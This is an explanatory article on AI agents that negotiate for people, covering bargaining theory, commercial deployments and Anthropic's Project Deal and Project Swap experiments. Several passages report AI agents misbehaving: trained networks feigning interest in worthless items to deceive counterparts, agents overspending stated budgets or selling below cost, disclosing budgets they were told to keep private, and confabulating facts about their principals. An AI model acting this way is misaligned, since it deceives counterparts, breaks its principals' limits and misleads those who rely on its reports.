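# AI agents that negotiate for people, and the protection of confidential information

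## What it means for AI agents to negotiate for people

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program makes and answers offers and settles terms for a person or an organisation. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s, at first for simple haggling over price under fixed rules. Newer ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and bargain in ordinary prose. Companies already use them to buy software and supplies. Deals in which both sides use a program are still rare outside experiments.

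An *agent* here is an AI system that acts and communicates for someone without needing approval for each step. The person or organisation it represents is its *principal*, and its *counterpart* is the agent on the other side, or the party behind that agent. The *mandate* is what the principal has authorised the agent to seek, concede, disclose and sign. A mandate can be very short. Chavez and Maes's *Kasbah* describes an early web marketplace from the MIT Media Lab in which a seller gave an agent six settings: an ideal price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline, the curve along which the price should fall, whether to get approval before closing, and whether to send an email after reaching a deal.

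A language-model agent gets its mandate in prose, along with anything else the principal provides, such as old contracts, emails and sales forecasts. All of this text is the agent's *private context*. The agent writes to the counterpart through a *message channel*, such as an email thread or a chat window. The negotiation ends with or without an *agreement*. The counterpart should see only the channel, but the model reads the whole private context before writing each message.

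Suppose a supplier of an industrial coating and a manufacturer that wants to buy it each have an agent. The supplier will accept no less than $60 a unit, and the manufacturer will pay up to $100. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each party still prefers a deal to no deal. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal, which here means prices between $60 and $100. At a price of *p* dollars, the supplier gains *p* − 60 and the manufacturer gains 100 − *p*, so the price determines how they split the total gain of $40 but doesn't change the total. If the manufacturer would pay at most $55, no price would suit both parties, and two competent agents should end the negotiation without a deal.

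Each side has something else to hide. The supplier can make its coating cheaply because of a curing step that its competitors don't know. The manufacturer needs the coating before it launches a product in six weeks.

### Three kinds of confidential information

*Confidential information* is anything the agent knows that its principal, or someone else with a claim to the information, does not want the counterpart to learn. *Leakage* is its disclosure to the counterpart, either in full or partly through hints. How much a leak matters depends on which of three kinds of information leaked.

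The first kind of confidential information is a party's bargaining position, which includes its limits, deadlines and alternatives. If the manufacturer's agent learns that the supplier would go down to $60, it can offer $61 and wait. If the supplier's agent learns that the manufacturer would pay up to $100, it can hold out for $99. Compared with an even split at $80, either leak costs the losing side $19 a unit. The loss is limited, since a party that knows its own limit can still refuse anything worse. The leaked information also becomes less useful over time, because costs and alternatives will have changed by the next contract, although two firms that trade every month may feel the effects of the same leak several times. The manufacturer's launch date is also part of its bargaining position, because a supplier that knows it can tell that the manufacturer cannot wait, but the date will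 be public in six weeks anyway.

The curing step is a *trade secret*, which is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret (the law has more exact tests). The $40 range does not measure the harm from disclosing it. Once the manufacturer's engineers have read how the step works, the disclosure cannot be reversed. They could make the coating themselves or take the method to a rival supplier, and the original supplier would then lose margin on sales to other customers. A better price on the present order would not undo any of that. Knowing the step would also reveal the supplier's bargaining position, since anyone who understands why the coating is cheap can estimate how low the supplier could go.

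An agent can serve its principal perfectly and still wrong a third party whose data it holds, so loyalty to the principal is not enough protection. The supplier's files hold the prices that its other customers pay, and the manufacturer's hold quotes from competing suppliers and the contact details of their staff. When such data leaks, the harm falls on someone outside the negotiation who gave the agent no mandate and may never hear of the leak. The principal may even gain. Vertice (2026), a seller of purchasing software, says that its negotiating agent used its knowledge of other vendors' pricing to put pressure on one vendor and saved the customer 21.3%. Whether an agent may use a price this way depends on the terms on which the vendor quoted it.

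Withholding information by default also carries risks. In another of Vertice's examples, a vendor wanted the customer to take 20% more licences at renewal. The agent responded with data showing that the customer's usage was falling, and the renewal closed 11.8% below the previous year's spend. A cautious firm might have told its agent not to share that data.

### From price schedules to free text

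Early work, such as Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994), concentrated on designing the conventions that computers would follow when negotiating. The choice of convention determines what information an agent benefits from hiding. Suppose a telephone collects bids from several carriers for each call. If the lowest bidder receives the price it bid, every carrier has a reason to pad its bid and to find out how low the others can go. If the lowest bidder receives the second-lowest bid instead, a carrier gains nothing by padding its bid and can state the lowest price it would accept.

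Two years later, Kasbah gave ordinary users programs that bargained for them. In Chavez and Maes's worked example, a seller asks 100 for a playing card and will go down to 50, while a buyer opens at 50 and will go up to 85, so the bargaining range is 50 to 85. Each agent moves its price at a steady rate towards its limit as the deadline nears, and the two would meet at about 71. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a later six-hour trial of a simplified version in October 1996, with about 200 people, play money and goods such as mugs and boxes of chocolates. The agents could request the current price or make a binding offer, but no message let them state their owners' plans. A rival program could still have worked out the lowest price an "anxious" agent would accept by asking for its price twice, because these agents lowered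 their price at a steady rate and every agent had the same five o'clock deadline. The trial's own agents did not try this. The designers had simplified them after early tests suggested that people were uneasy about delegating to a program they could not predict.

Since 2010, researchers have been able to compare their negotiating programs in a yearly tournament, the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. It began with 7 participants and has drawn more than 850 over 16 editions, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. The organisers give each agent a function that scores the possible deals. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains that these preferences stay private and fixed while the agents bargain. In the main league of 2025, the agents took turns, and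 each could accept the last offer, counter it or walk away. Much of the skill lies in guessing the other side's preferences from its offers, but this does not always help. In the 2025 supply-chain league, agents ran simulated factories and dealt with many partners at once. As in the previous year, the winners relied on rules of thumb about costs and risk rather than on elaborate models of their opponents. The organisers plan to include language models in later editions, and to reward agents for misleading their opponents as well as for the deal.

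*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained neural networks to negotiate in natural language. The training data was 5,808 written negotiations between pairs of people who had to divide a few books, hats and balls, without knowing what the items were worth to each other. Networks that merely imitated these people gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points out of 10 against human opponents, who averaged 5.8. After further training for reward, and with a method that simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing a reply, the networks averaged 4.6 points to the humans' 4.2. They also became more stubborn, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 57.2%. Some models misrepresented their private values by feigning interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later, although nobody had programmed them to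 do this.

Lewis and colleagues had to train a model for one small game. Researchers have since turned to general-purpose language models instructed by a written prompt, and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reviews this work and extends it to consumer purchases. By the end of 2025, such agents could trade real belongings in free text without human sign-off, as they did in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Kasbah's code could not set a price below the seller's floor, but a budget written into a prompt is only more text that the model may not follow. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000, and the agent committed him to $900. If a model can exceed a spending limit that its user has plainly stated, the user has no more reason to trust it to keep that limit secret.

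### Where agents negotiate now

Most reported use is in corporate purchasing, particularly for the many small contracts that human buyers have no time to negotiate. The best-known case is Walmart, which uses an agent from the company Pactum that has extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) attributes this to Pactum's website, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining that repeats the Walmart example, also cites Pactum. The study names Boeing and BP as customers of similar firms. It also lists two examples from Chinese online commerce: Alibaba's Accio, whose agents negotiate prices with suppliers, and FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Vertice claims more than 4,000 live software negotiations and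 average savings of 18%. These figures are decent evidence that the agents are in use but weak evidence of how well they bargain, because the companies reporting them have a product to sell.

Clients give their agents different amounts of authority. Vertice's customers can let the agent run a whole negotiation or review each round. In an October 2026 interview, which 鲍 summarised in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the purchasing start-up Lio, said that no client begins with a fully autonomous agent. Clients first approve every move on purchases of $10,000 or $20,000, then let the agent act alone on larger ones, sometimes worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lio keeps human engineers involved in supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil also argued that an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases below $50,000, because large companies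 didn't previously negotiate those at all. That is plausible if only price is at stake, but not if the agent has secrets in its private context. An agent that negotiates a small order of coating could reveal the manufacturer's launch, a risk the manufacturer avoids by paying the list price.

The vendors of all these purchasing products describe an agent for one side. A commercial deal between two agents was still news in November 2026, when the Russian fertiliser producer PhosAgro bought 100 metric tons of a chemical reagent from the Indian company Pharcos for about $323,000. The account in TASS's *AI agents of Russia, India made cross-border deal on Sber platform* comes from Sber, the Russian bank that runs the platform. PhosAgro's agent requested an offer from Pharcos's agent and negotiated price, volume and delivery. The platform checked whom each agent was acting for, and the payment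 system enforced the client's limits. AiF's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* reports that people followed the process and approved the result, and quotes a Sber executive as saying the purchase was entirely routine. AiF's *Цифровые контракты. Российский бизнес переведет сделки в среду ИИ-агентов* reports that Sber intends to build the same network into its platform for company agents, which more than 2,000 firms use. That figure covers firms that run agents of any kind on the platform, so it doesn't show how many will let their agents bargain with one another.

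Most of what researchers know about negotiations with agents on both sides therefore comes from tests. In the tests reported in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, language-model agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain, before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the study's theoretical benchmark of 1.25. NDTV Profit reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, on subjects including employment and rental contracts.

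Consumers are further behind. Assistants that answer email and book travel are spreading fast, and The Indian Express reports that Meta's had more than 500,000 users in its first week. Such an assistant may well have access to private information in its owner's mailbox, even if nobody meant it to negotiate. But *The Automated but Risky Game* found few systematic studies of consumers' agents facing those of businesses, and Jiaxin Pei, one of its researchers, told Stanford HAI in June 2025 that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the rules have not kept up. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has reportedly been asking law firms how human lawyers represent a client and still deal fairly. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during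 a negotiation, and how it can judge whether another agent is reliable without growing steadily more suspicious.

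## Why negotiators withhold information, and what withholding costs

Suppose the manufacturer wants 100,000 units of the coating, and the price would have settled near $80 with both limits hidden. A leak of the manufacturer's $100 limit can then cost it up to $2 million on the order. The loss may be smaller because the supplier would also lose a profitable sale if the talks collapsed, and the manufacturer may not believe the supplier would risk that by holding out for $100.

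Such a leak only moves money from one firm to the other, but secrecy can leave both worse off, because two parties that hide their limits will sometimes fail to find a price that both would have accepted.

### Deals that fail because the limits are hidden

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple way to trade when each side's limit is hidden. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade, in the standard version at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no trade and no second attempt. Let *v* be the most the buyer would pay and *c* the least the seller would accept. Suppose each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Each party knows its own limit but only the probability distribution of the other's.

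A buyer that raises its bid *b* slightly wins some extra trades, each worth *v* − *b* to it, but pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway. If the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4, its possible asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards, and the gain and loss balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, so the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for a seller facing this buyer gives an ask of 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In this equilibrium, the bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

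To apply this to the coating, suppose the scale runs from $30 to $130, so the required gap is $25. With its limit of $100, the manufacturer bids $85, the supplier asks $75, and they trade at $80. If the supplier's limit rises to $80, it asks a little over $88, the manufacturer still bids $85, and they do not trade, although any price between $80 and $100 would have suited both. On 100,000 units, the two firms together forgo $2 million. The leaked limit could have cost the manufacturer as much, but that money would have gone to the supplier.

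In equilibrium, the average gain over all possible pairs is 9/64, or 84% of the 1/6 available. The parties trade in 28% of cases but would benefit from trading in 50%, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. Only 16% of the value is lost because the deals that fail are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

### Why better rules do not solve the problem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no bargaining procedure can recover all the worthwhile deals lost when negotiators withhold information. They consider one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object. Each knows its own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a range in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether the buyer values the object more.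 Both parties care only about their expected gain in money, either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes funds. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The proof can cover every procedure at once because of the *revelation principle*. In any bargaining game, a go-between could ask the parties for their true limits and then play the game as they would have, with the same results. The proof therefore only has to cover procedures in which each side reports its limit and has no reason to lie.

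Removing the reason to lie requires an outside subsidy. The manufacturer has no motive to understate its limit if its report affects only whether it buys and not what it pays. It should therefore pay the supplier's limit, $60, whenever a deal is worthwhile. For the same reason, the supplier should receive the manufacturer's limit, $100. Both then report honestly, but someone else has to cover the $40 difference on every unit. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other payment rule avoids this shortfall. In the example with values from 0 to 1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which is the entire expected gain from trade. They also showed that no unsubsidised procedure can do better than the sealed-bid equilibrium in that example. A profit-seeking broker would make matters worse, because it would earn the most by allowing a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by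 at least 1/2.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If everyone knew that the supplier would accept $70 and the manufacturer would pay $90, the two could fix the price at $80 and would have no reason to misstate their limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. The only worthwhile trade is then between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 always achieves it. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* adds that the distribution of information matters and that the theorem can fail when the quantity is variable. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. A coating order departs from the theorem's conditions in at least two ways, because the firms can adjust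 the quantity and the same raw-material prices probably affect both their limits. The theorem therefore explains how these firms could lose a lot without either making a mistake, but it doesn't prove that they must lose anything.

Real negotiators can also try again after a failed deal. After the failed sale, anyone who knew the bidding strategies could work back from the $85 bid to the $100 limit and from the $88 ask to the $80 limit, and both firms would see that they had missed a deal. But if they had expected a second round, they would have revealed less in the first and held out longer, and waiting is costly too. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models this kind of bargaining and finds that the parties' information comes out gradually, and faster when delay costs them more. The party with the higher cost of delay usually does worse, though not under every assumption about the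 possible gains. A slow negotiation is costly for the manufacturer, which has a launch in six weeks, whether or not the supplier knows about the launch. In a dispute, the delay may be a strike or a lawsuit, with larger costs for both sides.

### How much negotiators lose in practice

The sealed-bid game has very many equilibria besides the one above. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) found that their efficiency ranges from the best attainable to zero. For instance, if the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, yet neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the eight laboratory experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, however, subjects captured a large part of the available gains from trade, and their bids roughly followed the straight-line pattern that Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium predicts.

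Bids that follow a straight line can still be too high or too low. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows what happens when bidders misjudge each other. A naive bidder assumes that the other side's price could be anything from 0 to 1. This is too optimistic, and the naive bidder demands 1/12 more than in equilibrium. A bidder that thinks the other side is naive expects tough demands and asks for 1/36 less than in equilibrium. The gaps and frequencies of trade in the table are from Crawford, and the shares of the gains follow from them.

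| How both sides bid | Gap needed between *v* and *c* | Pairs that trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | none | 50% | 100% |
| As in the equilibrium | 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| Naively | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Expecting a naive opponent | 1/6 | 35% | 93% |

In the last three rows, both sides start by hiding their limits, and the losses differ because the parties exaggerate by different amounts. Two negotiators can therefore hide their limits and still avoid most of the joint loss if both make moderate demands. If only one does, it gives up part of its own share.

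In the same example, a price fixed in advance at 1/2 realises three quarters of the possible gains, even though each side answers only yes or no and need say nothing more about its limit. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss from a fixed price is at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

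Field data also suggest that hidden information only partly explains why negotiations fall short. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2014) studied haggling at wholesale used-car auctions and estimated that 17–24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade although both could have gained, which wasted 12–23% of the available gains. Larsen also estimated that the parties could have achieved close to the full gains even with their information still private, so much of the waste at these auctions must have come from the way people bargained.

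### Arrow's paradox

A limit is worth hiding because revealing it can affect the price. The supplier's curing step is different because the supplier could sell it, perhaps by licensing the manufacturer to make its own coating. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why such a sale is difficult, a problem known as *Arrow's information paradox*. The manufacturer cannot judge the step's value until it knows what the step is, and by then it has no need to pay.

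Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep full property rights over the use of the information. He doubted that any law could provide them, because it is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Employees carry what they know from one firm to the next. Using the information productively reveals at least part of it, and any one purchaser can reproduce it at little cost and so destroy the original owner's monopoly.

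A buyer that cannot inspect information before paying for it may base its offer on the average value of information of that type. Suppose that one in five of the processes offered to the manufacturer would save it $1 million and the rest would save it nothing. It will pay at most $200,000 for a process it hasn't seen, which is probably too little to tempt a supplier whose process works. That supplier would like to prove that its process works, but unless a neutral intermediary can test the process for the buyer, the supplier gives away any details it reveals as proof.

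A supplier can face the same pressure when it is selling only the coating. A customer offered a surprisingly low price will want to know whether the product is any good, and the most convincing answer may be to explain how the coating is made.

### When the other side reads silence as bad news

Refusing to answer is not always safe either, because the other side can draw conclusions from silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this argument, now known as *unravelling*, with boxes of apples. A box may hold any number of apples up to 100. The seller can label it exactly, vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the label. A seller with 100 apples will say so. An unlabelled box can then hold at most 99, so a seller with 99 will also say so to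 avoid being taken for someone with fewer, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number in turn. A rational buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. If the buyer has time to take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported.

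Firms would also end up revealing their reservation prices if they could prove them. A manufacturer that could pay no more than $65 would open its books to get a low price. One with a limit of $70 would then open its own to avoid being mistaken for a customer with more to spend. Manufacturers with higher limits would follow in turn, until the supplier assumed that any manufacturer with closed books could pay the maximum. Limits mostly stay hidden because firms cannot prove them, since a board that records a $65 cap in its minutes can easily replace it.

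Sellers may not prove quality even when they could, because proof can be too expensive. Grossman considered goods for which verification costs more than the difference in value between the best and the worst. No seller then proves quality, and without some other way to signal it, good and bad sellers receive the same price. A warranty can replace disclosure. If the supplier promises to pay for any coating that peels within five years, it doesn't have to explain why its coating lasts, because the same promise would ruin the maker of a bad coating. The manufacturer gets the assurance it needs without learning anything about the curing step. For this to work, both sides must be able to see when the product has failed, and the customer must not be able to cause the failure through carelessness.

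Warranties are also useful when proving a fact would reveal other information. The production records that would prove the coating's quality would also describe the curing step. A supplier with an excellent process has as much reason to withhold those records as a supplier with a poor one, so a customer cannot conclude much from a refusal.

Unravelling also fails if the other side doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". The supplier cannot check whether the manufacturer has a launch coming up. If most customers have no such deadline and cannot easily prove that they have none, a customer that never mentions one looks like all the others. But if the supplier hears a rumour and asks, "We don't discuss our schedule" protects the manufacturer only if it gives that answer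 every time, including when the truth would help it. If it announces its relaxed schedules and refuses to comment on its tight ones, the supplier can infer that a refusal means a tight schedule.

People are often less sceptical than these models assume. Crawford cites research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on filmgoers, who fail to infer that a film is weak when the studio withholds it from critics before its release. A negotiator who withholds information may benefit from similar inattention, but it would be unwise to rely on this when the counterpart is a professional negotiator.

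### What to share and what to hold back

So far the two firms have bargained over price alone. Most contracts cover other terms too, and some information about those terms is worth sharing. Suppose delivery in four weeks instead of eight is worth $8 a unit to the manufacturer and costs the supplier $3. Payment in 30 days instead of 90 is worth $5 a unit to the supplier and costs the manufacturer $1. Agreeing to both raises the joint gain by $9 a unit, from $40 to $49, or by $900,000 on the whole order. To find this exchange, each firm has to learn which term matters more to the other. If both conceal their priorities, they may settle on the midpoints, six weeks and 60 days. Assuming the costs and benefits change evenly with time, they would then lose half of the extra gain.

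A party can reveal its priorities without revealing its limit, because its priorities show only how much it values one package over another, not the worst terms it would accept. If the manufacturer were willing to pay $10 more for every possible package, its limit would rise from $100 to $110, but it would still give up as much as before for faster delivery. In practice the separation is imperfect. For example, a customer that insists on delivery within four weeks strongly hints that it needs the goods for something in week five or six.

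Sharing the order of priorities is also safer than sharing how much each is worth. A supplier that knows fast delivery is worth $8 a unit to the manufacturer can charge $7.50 for it, even if it costs the supplier only $3. The manufacturer does better to say that delivery matters more to it than payment terms, or to offer two packages that it values equally and let the supplier choose. It also shouldn't assume that the supplier's stated priorities are sincere. The networks that Lewis and colleagues trained learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them, and a human negotiator can do the same. Exchanging concessions simultaneously gives some protection, since a party that pretends to want something may have to give up something it values to get it.

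The case for sharing priorities rests more on arithmetic like this than on any result as general as Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Bargaining over several things at once is much harder to analyse than bargaining over one. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) describes two parties and two assets as a minimal departure from the classical setting, and even that case requires three private numbers to characterise each party.

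A party should also volunteer favourable facts that it can easily prove, such as the falling usage figures in Vertice's renewal example, because a careful counterpart will otherwise assume the worst. It should normally keep its limit and its deadline private. It can seldom prove them when disclosure would help, and disclosing them when it would not help costs the party money. It should also keep its trade secrets private, and offer a warranty to a customer that needs reassurance about quality.

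Alternatives are harder to classify, because a negotiator gains by revealing one only if it is strong, and otherwise does better to hide it. If the manufacturer has a quote of $70 from a rival supplier, showing it would probably bring the price down. But the rival may have given that quote in confidence. These bargaining models assume that whoever knows a fact is free to disclose it, so they leave out the rival's loss.

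## How an agent is briefed, bargains and closes a deal

An agent that works without approval has to rely on what its principal told it beforehand, whereas a human buyer can decide what to reveal during the conversation and call the office when the other side raises something unexpected. In December 2025, Anthropic tested agents of this kind on both sides of every deal. The principals were 69 Anthropic employees, who had things to sell and $100 each to spend.

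### One sale from start to finish

Each employee first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped a *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to a language model before a conversation begins.

A participant called Rowan wanted to buy a bicycle and asked for an agent that would talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agents had no assigned partners and met in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The software called on them at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Rowan's agent announced that it was looking for any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. An agent acting for Celine offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of some repair for about $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, pointing to the tyres and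 the latch. Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agreed at once.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market side by side, and only one counted. In that one, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. The agents never consulted their owners, and one bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

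Rowan's agent revealed its whole budget in its first post. This probably did Rowan little harm, because every participant had the same $100 and the figure was easy to guess. But a purchasing agent that posted a private limit in the same way would reveal the secret before it had found anyone to bargain with. A careless message also reaches the most readers while the agent is still looking for a partner. If the manufacturer's agent advertised that it needed 100,000 units of coating within four weeks, rival manufacturers could also read the post and guess that a launch was near.

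Agents can also say false things about their principals. In a long exchange about a day out with an employee's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving house and now had a complicated situation with chairs. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human online. These details were harmless, but it would be harmful if the manufacturer's agent invented a quote from a rival supplier, and the manufacturer might not find out.

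### Unequal agents

The three extra markets allowed a comparison between models, with the same people offering the same goods in all four markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than participants with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person in the real market took part in about five. Opus also got better prices. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling a given item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, while the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold Celine's bike for $65, but the same buyer got it for $38 when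 Haiku was selling. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising partners.

If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, since the seller's agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45. A better agent therefore gets its user a better price mainly when the other side lacks one. A firm may still have to pay for one to avoid being the weaker party.

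*The Automated but Risky Game* had found a similar imbalance in simulated shopping, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Compared with negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, weak buyers paid a strong seller 1.1% to 2.1% more, and weak sellers received 6.9% to 14.1% less from a strong buyer. The study calls this a loss of profit, but the figures are average prices, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. If the coating costs the supplier $60 a unit and its agent gets 14.1% less than $80, the price is $68.70 and the profit drops from $20 to $8.70. The comparison uses only the 39 negotiations that all seven pairings of models completed, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other markets.

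The people in Anthropic's experiment did not notice any of this. They rated deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both parties, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight of them were represented by Haiku in one mixed market and by Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

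They probably could not have noticed, because a principal sees the price its agent obtained but not the price a better agent would have obtained. Anthropic could measure the gap only because it had put the same goods on sale four times. Leaks are hard to notice for the same reason. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reveals that it could pay up to $100, and the supplier then holds out for $92. The manufacturer sees a deal $8 below its limit and may well be pleased with its agent. A principal's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that its agent bargained well or kept a secret.

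These findings all come from a pilot in which volunteers from one company's San Francisco office traded cheap belongings with colleagues, using money they had been given. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and warns that agents in commercial use may face counterparts that try to trick them into revealing information. The gap between the models is probably real, since Anthropic assigned them at random, but nobody knows how large it would be between two companies with lawyers and a contract at stake.

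### Agents that break their limits

A weak negotiator may still stay within its instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* tested whether nine models did, giving buyers budgets that ranged from below the seller's cost to above the list price. At the lowest budgets, no sensible deal was possible, so a competent agent should have walked away.

The worst buyer, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were among the stronger negotiators in the study, but they still overspent in nearly 3% of cases, against 0.4% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. As a seller facing buyers on low budgets, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices below its cost almost 18.5% of the time.

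A firm can prevent these particular failures with a few lines of ordinary code that compare the agreed price with the limit and block the deal if the price breaches it. The payment system on Sber's platform enforced its clients' limits in much the same way.

That check would miss other failures. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the list price. In a sample of these conversations that the researchers read, the seller often began by asking about the budget. The buyers had instructions not to disclose it unless strictly necessary, but many disclosed it readily. The sellers then made offers near that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted without objecting. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not overpay in this way.

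Agents also bargained less hard when they had a generous budget. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, so the average discount shrank as budgets grew. The best and worst budget levels differed by nearly nine percentage points. Telling an agent the limit can therefore cost its principal money, even if the agent never mentions it. The agent's behaviour may also give the limit away. If it instantly accepts a supplier's first offer of $92, the supplier will probably open higher next time.

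Agents with too little to spend sometimes kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the conversation reached the maximum number of rounds. The researchers saw this most often in weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

Of these results, Project Deal retested only the weaker agent's disadvantage on newer models, and Anthropic points out the similarity. Project Deal was not designed to test impossible budgets or prices above list, so it does not show whether newer models still overspend, overpay or haggle past a final offer. The rates for those failures come from nine models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The researchers also avoided tuning their prompts, to see how the models behaved with little guidance. A firm that tested its instructions carefully might do better with the same models.

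### Tone matters less than information

One employee in Project Deal asked his agent to be friendly because he would be trading with coworkers, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out everyone who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After accounting for the asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect on selling prices. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to find a buyer, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

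With so few people, this null result is weak evidence. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be a saving of about $3, which is more than Opus saved its buyers. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel and gives better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Re-running the trades removes much of the luck in a single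 market, although the repeats still involve the same people and books.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because of what they did not know about their principals. An agent that has misjudged its principal's taste will bargain hard for the wrong book. To measure how well the agents knew these tastes, Anthropic asked the participants to rank ten books and compared their rankings with the ones their agents produced from a five-minute chat. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 of the 45 pairs right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is only about a fifth of the way from guesswork to full agreement.

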